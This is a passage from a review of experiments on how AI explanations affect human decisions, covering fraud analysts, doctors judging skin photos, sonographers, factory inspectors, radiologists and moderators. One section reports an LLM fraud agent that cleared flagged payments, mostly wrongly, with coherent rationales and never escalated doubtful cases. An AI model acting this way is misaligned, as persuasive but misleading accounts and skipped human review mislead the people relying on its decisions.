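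Some of these figures are guesses. The researchers couldn't tell from the data how often a declined customer pays with another card, so they assumed half do. They repeated the analysis with many other values, including fraud costs from one to six times the amount, and the differences in regret between groups were never significant.

### The second experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave each group 500 payments that the analysts had not seen before and kept the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would decide correctly, and added ten minutes to the decision time.

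Martin and colleagues compared their simulated analysts with this trial. They described five of its seven groups; the other two saw placebo explanations. One placebo listed factors the researchers picked at random from those the model uses. The other listed true but irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or whether the amount contained a 4, with red or green assigned at random. The trial therefore had all four kinds of group needed to test reason codes.

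The last column of the table subtracts the ten minutes for each escalation, leaving the analysts' own average review time.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Average time | Escalated | Average time without the added ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 43.8 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38.1 s |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48.1 s |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 48.8 s |
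| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 42.1 s |
| Score with random factors | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49.1 s |
| Score with irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 52.6 s |

The score cut the average time by 28 seconds, mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments. Adding SHAP explanations raised the average by 16 seconds and adding TreeInterpreter explanations raised it by 14, and both increases were statistically significant. The analysts' own review time was longer with every kind of explanation, including the placebos, than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues had expected explanations to direct attention to the relevant data, but concluded that the explanations mainly gave analysts more to read.

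None of the explanations changed regret significantly, and neither placebo did clearly worse than the real ones. Explanations may still affect how much money is lost, though. Martin and colleagues put the 90% margin of error at roughly 2 percentage points either way for both the score and SHAP, so SHAP could have lowered regret by about 2 points or raised it by about 3. Those are large changes when regret is only about 9%.

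The analysts' decisions give more detail:

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 29.9 |
| Score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 37.3 |
| Score with SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 27.8 |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 28.4 |
| Score with LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 30.7 |
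| Score with random factors | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 28.7 |
| Score with irrelevant factors | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 20.4 |

Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% when they also saw real explanations. A true drop of 10 points would be serious, but this one could easily be chance. Each group had only about 75 frauds (15% of 500 payments), and analysts caught roughly 37 of them with the score and 29 with SHAP or LIME. With groups that small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about 380 frauds, or some 2,500 payments.

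Analysts declined fewer payments when they saw explanations, although the usual worry is that reason codes make staff accept more flags. They declined 17.0% of payments with the score and between 12.2% and 15.5% with real explanations, a significant decrease except with TreeInterpreter. With the placebos they declined about 13%, so the content of the explanations probably wasn't the cause. Analysts may have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on, since their decline rate had already fallen from 22.4% to 17.0% when the score appeared, before they saw any explanations.

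Signal detection analysis suggests that LIME made analysts less ready to decline transactions but changed little in their ability to tell fraud from legitimate transactions. That ability, measured by d′, was 1.16 with the score and 1.12 with LIME, while c, which rises as people accept fewer flags, went from 0.60 to 0.85. With SHAP, d′ fell to 0.95, which would indicate a loss of ability if the drop were not due to chance.

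The LIME group had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret. Approving more payments tends to raise accuracy when only 15% are fraudulent. Approving all of them would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any group was. But approving a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as declining a legitimate payment of the same amount, so analysts can make fewer mistakes and still lose more money. According to Martin and colleagues, the payments shown with LIME may also have been harder, because the fraud model alone would have lost more on them than on the payments shown with only the score.

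### More confidence, same decisions

After each payment, analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "I'm sure". They chose 5 for 12% of decisions with data only and 24% with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that this share rose to 27% with SHAP explanations, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. Analysts also rated the information as good for 54% of payments with the score and 60% to 68% with real explanations.

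Analysts were most certain with LIME, where regret was also highest. They did not escalate significantly fewer payments with explanations than with the score, although more certain analysts should need a senior colleague less often.

When the factors were placebos, either random or irrelevant, confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone, and analysts rated the information worse than when they had only the payment data. Because the placebo groups came last, this drop also makes it unlikely that practice alone had raised confidence.

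The analysts could therefore tell sensible reasons from nonsense, but neither recognising a bad explanation nor having a good one helped them find fraud. The experiment didn't measure whether correct flags had sensible-looking reasons more often than wrong ones did.

### Why the experiments disagree

In the first experiment, the score seemed to make decisions worse, and explanations seemed to undo some of the harm. In the second, the score raised accuracy and explanations added nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the first experiment's design, especially its artificial fraud rate and its use of accuracy as a measure. They also write that the first experiment found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two results on explanations differ less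 than they seem to.

The fraud rate can't explain the rest by arithmetic alone. If the analysts had declined the same shares of frauds and legitimate payments in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy in the first experiment would still have been lower with the score (72%) than with data only (77%).

Discernment doesn't depend on the fraud rate. With the score alone, it rose from 5 points in the first experiment to 37 in the second. That 32-point rise is too large to be due to chance in the selection of payments. In every other group that appeared in both experiments, discernment rose by only 9 to 16 points. Explanations looked useful in the first experiment largely because analysts did so badly with the score alone.

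Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual number of frauds may have clashed with what the analysts expected. That could have lowered performance generally, but it doesn't explain why the score-only group suffered most. By the second experiment, the analysts had also used the score in an earlier trial and could escalate payments they found difficult. Neither experiment can separate these influences. The second is still the better guide to the shop's review work because it has more payments, a realistic fraud rate and a score-only group that performed plausibly.

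### What three analysts cannot show

Three people are too few to show how much analysts differ from one another. The researchers assigned payments to the groups at random, and the results on speed still held when they allowed for differences between the three analysts. But the same three took part in both experiments, so the second doesn't show whether other analysts would react the same way. No other analysts were available for this work, and Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether less experienced people would benefit more.

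Everyone also worked through the stages in the same order, from data to score to explanations. Practice may therefore account for some of the time the score appeared to save. It is less likely to account for the delay that explanations caused, since practice should have made analysts faster. The researchers think practice may explain why SHAP took longer than the random factors, since SHAP was the first explanation shown and analysts could have learned to ignore unhelpful ones by the end. But the analysts' own review time was almost the same for both, at 48 and 49 seconds. The published averages differ because analysts escalated cases more often with SHAP.

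The results may not carry over to a benefit agency whose caseworkers review every flag above a threshold, because the shop had already removed the highest-scoring payments. Reason codes might more often have pointed to something decisive in those payments. The experiments also could not show whether analysts would learn to use the reasons over several months, because nobody told them during the trials which decisions had been right.

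There is little public evidence on how fraud analysts work more generally. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes a median review time of six minutes and notes that no public source gives a figure. It also assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate alerts. In the second experiment, the shop's analysts wrongly declined between 8% and 19% of legitimate payments. The two settings differ, so the assumption may still be right, but the gap shows how far a plausible guess can be from the few available measurements.

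### What the analysts said about the reasons

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts described three ways of using the explanations. One found that the explanations could point to data worth a closer look, but paid attention to them only if they regularly matched past experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and reviewed faster as a result. The third read them carefully, checked them against the payment data, and expected to get faster after learning to trust them. Amarasinghe and colleagues think this checking may account for some of the delay, and that analysts might do less of it with live payments. One analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than normal work because there were far fewer payments to review in the time available.

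These accounts suggest that average times and error rates may combine analysts who use the reasons differently. An analyst who ignores the reasons loses little time but doesn't benefit from them. One who checks each reason may catch a bad one, but also spends time checking the correct ones.

All three wanted to make the right decision quickly, but said the balance between accuracy and speed varies. Their managers tell them what to prioritise, and may change the instructions for a busy sales period such as Black Friday. Percent dollar regret uses fixed costs, so it can't reflect those changes.

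The analysts also suggested giving reasons that they could easily check against other data on the screen and compare with how their team usually decides. They thought it would help to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments. One asked for all the important information in one window, to avoid scrolling. Most of these requests concern evidence and past results, which a list of six coloured factors doesn't provide.

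Martin and colleagues later asked analysts from the experiment to rate, from 0 to 4, how important each factor was to different judgements. The factors in the explanations averaged between 2.05 and 2.21 as grounds for suspecting fraud, but below 1.3 as grounds for considering a payment legitimate. The ratings for legitimacy were low because analysts did not look for particular factors in a legitimate payment. This could limit how much any short list of factors helps an analyst clear a wrong flag.

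### When an AI agent writes the reasons

A language model can present the same information as a written argument and recommend a decision. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested an AI agent that investigates payments after a classifier has scored them. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024. It could look up the payment's details, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the other accounts involved, and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict with a written rationale.

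The test used 60 payments from PaySim, a synthetic set of mobile money transfers. Half were fraudulent, and all had scores between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labeling as fraudulent every payment that scored at least 0.5 gave 43 correct decisions. The agent got 39 right. It disagreed with the classifier on eight payments, always to clear one that the classifier had labeled fraudulent, and it was wrong about six of them. Each time, it gave a coherent rationale that cited the payment's similarity to a legitimate past case.

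In one case, a fraudulent payment had a score of 0.677, and nine different senders had paid into the receiving account. The agent called the score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but cleared the payment because the nearest legitimate past case was closer than the nearest fraudulent one.

Eight departures are too few to show that the agent's changes generally do more harm than good, and a newer model might do better. Sharma points out that all the agent's tools drew on the classifier and the data behind it, so the agent had no independent evidence for correcting the score. The agent could have sent doubtful cases to a person, but it never did in the 60 investigations.

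The paper measured the agent's decisions and did not include fraud analysts. Sharma calls the coherent rationales a source of misplaced confidence, but nobody tested whether they would make an analyst more confident. An analyst who read the file on the nine senders might have accepted the agent's argument, or might have noticed that the agent had passed over its strongest evidence.

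## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians judged photographs of skin conditions with the help of an AI. Reasons written by a language model, similar to the arguments of Sharma's fraud-checking agent, made the lay people more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. The physicians seemed to resist wrong diagnoses, but the experiment was poorly suited to testing this.

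Nature Medicine published the work on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a post by Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department. The detailed figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

Each lay participant saw twelve photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). A tutorial had taught them the usual warning signs, such as an irregular border. A classifier also gave an answer for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten of the twelve.

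The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One gave only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence, so it served as a score-only arm. Another added a heat map of the areas that counted most towards the diagnosis. A third added three similar photographs from the training data, all with the diagnosis the classifier had given. The last added a short bulleted list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could interpret images.

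Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the visible reasons for that diagnosis, including only criteria it was certain of. The list was therefore not based on how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, and it included no evidence against that diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the reasons sound more confident.

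Some participants in each group diagnosed the photograph themselves before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer straight away.

### Lay people accepted more advice, right and wrong

The table covers the participants who diagnosed first. It gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Over all photographs |
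|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who got a photograph wrong when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI. A fall in accuracy on those photographs is therefore an equal rise in acceptance of wrong advice. Compared with the prediction alone, the language model's reasons raised acceptance of right advice by a further 4.8 points and of wrong advice by a further 6.5. Discernment therefore fell by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so there is no sign that the reasons helped people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

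The evidence that people accepted more is stronger. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, but the two combined were (p = 0.032). Heat maps changed both acceptance rates by less than a percentage point.

Using the formula from the theory section, the language model's reasons break even when the AI is right 58% of the time:

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.58

This classifier was right 83% of the time, so its users did better with the reasons. At the invented benefit agency where 60% of flags are right, the same shifts in acceptance would almost cancel out. At the agency where 12% are right, the shifts would lower the share of correct decisions by about 5 points. These figures are rough because each of the two shifts could be off by more than 7 points.

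Averaged over all four displays, AI advice raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by only 0.5, an increase that could be due to chance. Someone who considers a missed melanoma much worse than a needless visit to the doctor would therefore value the advice less than the overall gain in accuracy suggests.

One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks unusual but is not cancer. The classifier labeled it a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. This reason could mislead lay readers because asymmetry is a real warning sign, which left them no obvious ground for objecting.

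Xu and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to rate how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people's accuracy improved about 12 points more with the language model's reasons than with a heat map. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, the language model's reasons lowered their accuracy 12 points more than a heat map did. The dermatologists agreed only moderately with one another, so the division into good and poor explanations is approximate. Still, these results give little support to the idea that better-written reasons would protect people from wrong advice.

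### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

The physicians had a harder task, which was to enter up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and their list included the right diagnosis 16.1% of the time.

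All four displays helped them a great deal. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| What physicians saw | First diagnosis right | Any of three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With language model's reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In an article for MIT's news service, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. This is true of their first diagnosis, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the language model's reasons has a margin of error of about 13 points. If a correct answer among any of their three diagnoses counts, the physicians did best with the heat map. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations made the physicians less accurate, but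 it also gives no reason to expect explanations to help.

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, however it was displayed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training instead of following the AI's mistakes, and Columbia DBMI likewise describes expertise as a firewall. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. If a physician first types "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switches to the AI's wrong answer, eczema, she has accepted wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed because both answers are wrong.

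A rough calculation suggests that the experiment could easily have missed a drop in physicians' accuracy proportional to the one seen in lay people. Lay people who read the language model's reasons lost 21 points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, or roughly 30% of their correct answers. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only about 3.5 points. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups averaging 19 people, and each physician saw two wrong diagnoses for the four main conditions, so a 3.5-point drop in one group amounts to one or two answers.

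Because the two tasks differed in difficulty, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if she was right on some of the images the AI got right but on none of those it got wrong. After adjusting for age, experience and other traits, they found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 13.0 points.

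This comparison is fairer, but its measure has a similar weakness. A student who ignored the AI and misdiagnosed the difficult images would also count as deferential. The adjustment did not include accuracy without AI, so students may appear more deferential partly because they knew less. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others). People with weaker skills are more likely to misdiagnose both of the images that the AI got wrong, even if they ignore its advice.

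If anything, the physicians may have relied too little on the language model's reasons. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose about 10 points less with those reasons than with the prediction alone, though this difference could also be due to chance. They may have distrusted the prose, or found something to disagree with in the reasons for a correct diagnosis.

One result does favour explanations. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the language model's reasons, compared with 0.08 before they had any AI advice. A stronger link could help in a clinic, because an unsure doctor can refer the patient to a specialist. For lay people, however, the language model's reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

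### Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues state in their preprint's abstract that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong. The evidence in the preprint's tables is weaker than this claim suggests. Among lay people, final accuracy was 0.5 points higher for those who made a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion (range 1.7 points lower to 2.6 points higher). Among physicians, it was 2.0 points lower for those who diagnosed first (range 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher). Xu and colleagues also write that the order may not influence final performance.

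Accuracy could be equal even if people who saw the AI's answer first accepted more right and more wrong advice, because the two effects might cancel out. To check for this, the researchers compared the share of deferential participants. When the AI's answer came first, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read the language model's reasons. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment.

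Columbia DBMI nevertheless reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. The recommendation is plausible, but the figures support it only as a hypothesis to test in a larger trial. The two groups also gave their final answers under different conditions. Those who diagnosed first could still see the AI's advice, whereas the others answered after it had disappeared.

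Recording their own diagnosis first gave lay people little protection. All the losses in the first table, including the 21-point loss with the language model's reasons, occurred among people who had done this.

### How much individual clinicians differ

People can also react in opposite ways to the same explanation, which an average can hide. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. The clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, with a model's estimate in the second (the score-only condition), and with the estimate and an explanation in the third.

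The model gave a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks. Its explanation marked parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from its training data, with heat maps. This was meant to let a clinician reason that the fetus looks like a 30-week fetus she has seen before.

| Stage | Average error | Confidence (1 to 5) | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 3.18 | 35% |
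| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 | 70% |
| With an explanation as well | 14.3 days | 3.39 | 73% |

The model's estimate reduced the average error by nearly eight days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The published test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician's own results across the two stages is more sensitive, but the published individual results still give a margin of error of about 3 days, so the explanation's true effect could be anything from a reduction in error of more than four days to a small increase.

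Six of the ten participants made smaller errors with explanations, and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from 7.1 days smaller to 4.6 days larger. Age, experience and earlier attitudes to AI did not predict who would improve, but with ten participants the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

Part of this variation may be unrelated to the explanations, because a clinician who estimates the same ages on two different days will do somewhat better on one of them. The researchers would have needed a second round with the model's estimate alone to measure this. Explanations also always came last, so practice might account for some of the improvement.

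But the clinicians' comments suggest their reactions really did differ. One of the two who improved most said that seeing which parts of the image the model used increased her trust and understanding. Her agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. Another clinician said the explanations had made her lose interest in the algorithm's output. Her agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and her error rose by 4.4 days.

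These two clinicians' accuracy rose or fell with their acceptance of the model's estimates. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who had copied it would have done better than the group did at any stage. The other clinician who improved by 7.1 days is an exception, because she agreed with the model on only 29% of images without explanations and 37% with them. She may have used the explanations to look at the images differently. She said the algorithm had shown her where to look, though it was sometimes completely off.

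### Appropriate reliance on an estimate

Measuring discernment requires advice that is either right or wrong, but an estimate of age can be wrong by a day or a month. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared the model's estimate with the clinician's first estimate. Relying on the model was appropriate if its estimate was closer to the truth, and ignoring it was appropriate if its estimate was further away. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if her new estimate was closer to the model's than her first was.

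Suppose a fetus is 210 days old. A clinician first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 225, and changes hers to 215. The model's error was 15 days and her first error was 10, so the change counts as overreliance under this measure. Yet her new estimate is 5 days out, closer than before, because her error and the model's were in opposite directions. The measure therefore tests whether she had good reason to follow the model, rather than whether following it helped her. An organisation that predicts amounts, such as the size of an overpayment, would also have to choose whether to grade staff on their reliance or their results.

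By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be chance. The clinicians also moved about as far towards the model's estimates in both stages. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

(new estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

In the example, this is 15 / 25, or 0.6, which means the clinician moved 60% of the way to the model's estimate. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change, so explanations didn't clearly affect either appropriate reliance or the clinicians' general readiness to follow the model. With explanations, the clinicians underrelied on the model about twice as often as they overrelied on it, which is unsurprising because the model was much more accurate than they were.

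Explanations did not increase trust, although Nicolson and colleagues had expected them to. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly at the same stage. They finished the study less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 beforehand).

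Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful tended to reduce their errors more (a correlation of 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues contrast this unusual result with work by Nagendran and colleagues on prescribing, in which doctors' opinions of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much it influenced them. One result from ten people is too little evidence for a hospital to rely on clinicians' ratings.

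The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing them with a growth chart. They are not trained to judge it by eye, and none of the ten had used heat maps to analyse images before. One found it confusing that the marked areas were often unrelated to the image she was examining. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that explanations based on visual similarity may have conflicted with how clinicians reason, and that explanations tied to diagnostic guidelines might produce more consistent reactions.

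### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis tried explanations closer to specialists' own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) built a system whose explanations closely matched those dermatologists gave. Compared with ordinary AI advice, these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system but, according to Xu and colleagues, did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy.

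A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find an improvement. It compared 76 dermatologists' diagnoses with plain AI support to their diagnoses with AI support that included explanations. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas that doctors identify and the share of harmless moles that they clear, so a doctor can't raise it just by calling more moles cancerous.

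This is the clearest evidence from these clinical experiments that explanations can help professionals more than a prediction alone, because the participants were specialists in the task and the study compared explanations with AI support alone, not with unaided diagnosis. But balanced accuracy does not separate cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. The dermatologists may have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or they may simply have accepted more advice from an accurate system, as the lay people who judged cars and moles did.

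With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If explanations had no effect on anyone, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence for an average gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that most dermatologists would benefit.

The contrast with the sonographers fits the theory that explanations help when people can compare them with their own knowledge. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and knows how much weight to give it. The sonographers had no practice judging age from the texture or shape of a skull. The two studies differ in too many other ways, including the number of participants and the accuracy of the AI, to prove that this was the reason.

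Other results don't show a simple advantage for experts. Nicolson and colleagues report that in an X-ray reading experiment by Gaube and colleagues, explanations could help doctors who were not experts in the task, but did not significantly help those who were. Experts may already see what an explanation points out. Less expert doctors have more to gain from having their attention directed, if they know enough to assess what they see. The lay people in the melanoma experiment had only a short tutorial.

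### From pictures to reason codes

Most of these experiments explained predictions made from images, using heat maps. As Nicolson and colleagues point out, a heat map shows which part of an image the model relied on but not what it detected there. A reason code names the factor, such as "second change of address this year". The heat maps' negligible effect on lay people is therefore weak evidence about whether a list of factors would sway caseworkers.

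The language model's bulleted reasons are closer to reason codes because they name specific features in a few words. They also influenced lay people more than the other explanations did. Xu and colleagues suggest that prose is easier to take in than a heat map or a set of photographs, which the reader has to interpret or compare. They add that a reader who has seen the words "irregular border" may start to see an ambiguous border as irregular. Similarly, a caseworker who reads "declared income differs from employer's record" might start to see an untidy payslip as a sign of fraud.

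Reason codes based on SHAP or a scorecard should be more faithful to the classifier than GPT-4V's lists, because they are calculated from the classifier itself. But they are often harder to check. Someone reading GPT-4V's list can look for an irregular border in the photograph, while a caseworker may not have the evidence on a benefit claim on screen.

Similar problems have appeared in medical decisions that don't depend on images. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. The medical students who read GPT-4o's lists of supporting symptoms also did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

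Xu and colleagues propose adapting explanations to the user's first judgement. A clinician who agrees with the AI on a routine case would see a brief rationale. One who disagrees would see more evidence, such as similar cases or features that conflict with the AI's answer. Their experiment did not test this design, and the language model's reasons supported only the AI's diagnosis. A benefit agency could try a simple version by adding the strongest factor against each flag to the usual reason codes. It could then check whether caseworkers accepted fewer wrong flags without rejecting more correct ones.

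## Experiments with staff in other occupations

Inspectors at a Siemens electronics factory made about 13 mistakes on 200 circuit boards when they had only a classifier's score, and about three when a heat map also showed them where to look. On average, the fraud analysts and the doctors gained far less from explanations. Marking the offending words in a post made content moderators faster. But explanations did little for police officers or security specialists, and they led people screening proposals for a health competition to reject more good ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the inspectors and moderators could check at a glance what the explanation pointed to.

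### Heat maps for factory inspectors and radiologists

For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues invited everyone on one shift at the Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to take part in an experiment. The 48 workers in the final sample knew the products and had nearly 14 years' experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect, such as a missing component. Beside each photograph, they saw a picture of a faultless board, as in their normal work, and a classifier's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the classifier could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

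The researchers ran a similar experiment online, in which 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion.

Both groups judged every image, including those the classifier had cleared. The table therefore counts how often they followed the classifier, whether it flagged an image or cleared it. As in the melanoma study, balanced accuracy gives bad and good images equal weight.

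| Staff and display | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Discernment (points) | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, score | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Inspectors, score with heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| Radiologists, score | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Radiologists, score with heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 | 83.8% | 90.4% |

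The inspectors' balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. They spent about five seconds on each board with or without the heat map.

The classifier's published accuracy implies that it made five mistakes, missing two defective boards and rejecting three sound ones. Inspectors who saw only the score would have done better to follow the classifier every time. Those who saw heat maps did slightly better than the classifier and overruled nearly all of its mistakes, so they were not simply accepting more of its recommendations.

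With the score alone, inspectors missed about five defects. The classifier missed only two, so the inspectors must have approved at least three boards that it had correctly flagged. A low score gave them a reason to search a board but didn't show them where to look, and they had about ten seconds for each one. The heat map marked a spot that they could compare with the same spot on the faultless board. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of the work, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the inspectors.

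The finding on wrong outputs comes from only five images. Inspectors caught 86% of these mistakes without a heat map, so the mistakes were probably fairly obvious. Defects were also more common in the experiment than on a real production line. The researchers left out six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board, but including them did not change the conclusions.

The radiologists' results are harder to interpret. Their balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points with heat maps, but they found no more lesions and only raised fewer false alarms. They reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays with the score alone, and on about 10 with heat maps. The classifier had correctly cleared 40 of the 43, and those 40 accounted for most of the false alarms and nearly all of the improvement.

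Benefit caseworkers could not gain in this way, because they never see the claims that the classifier clears. An explanation has to help them with the flags, especially the wrong ones. The radiologists overruled wrong outputs slightly less often with heat maps (50.8% of the time) than without them (57.7%). This difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is at least 8 points, but there is no sign that heat maps helped them find the classifier's mistakes, two of which were lesions it had missed.

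If we take the estimates at face value, the radiologists accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the correct outputs and 6.9 points more of the wrong ones. The greater acceptance helped on balance, because the classifier was right on 90% of the X-rays and needed to be right on only about 42% for the gains to equal the losses.

### Marked words for content moderators

Zhang and colleagues suggested content moderation as a natural use for highlighted words. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested something similar on 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator decided whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules. They saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the rule that the post had supposedly broken, and a third with labels marking the words that broke the rule and how they did so. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example,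 one label would mark the target of the attack and another the dehumanising comparison.

Without an explanation, moderators took an average of 18.1 seconds per post. Labels cut this by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 seconds. Over 800 posts, that saves about 18 minutes in four hours of work. Showing the rule made no difference to speed.

The experiment had no score-only arm, but the group of posts shown with a rule comes close to one. A classifier that sorts posts by type of violation would produce this kind of output, such as "dehumanising speech", without marking the words at fault. The time saved therefore seems to come from the marked words rather than from learning which rule the post was flagged under. Most credit-style reason codes, such as "length of residence", are closer to the marked words because they concern a single case, but they don't direct the reader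 to the evidence.

To imitate a classifier's mistakes, the researchers included some harmless posts (10%) and some harmful posts with a wrong explanation (another 10%). Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on these posts. Moderators who saw explanations were not significantly more or less likely to remove harmless posts. They made about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts in each condition, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

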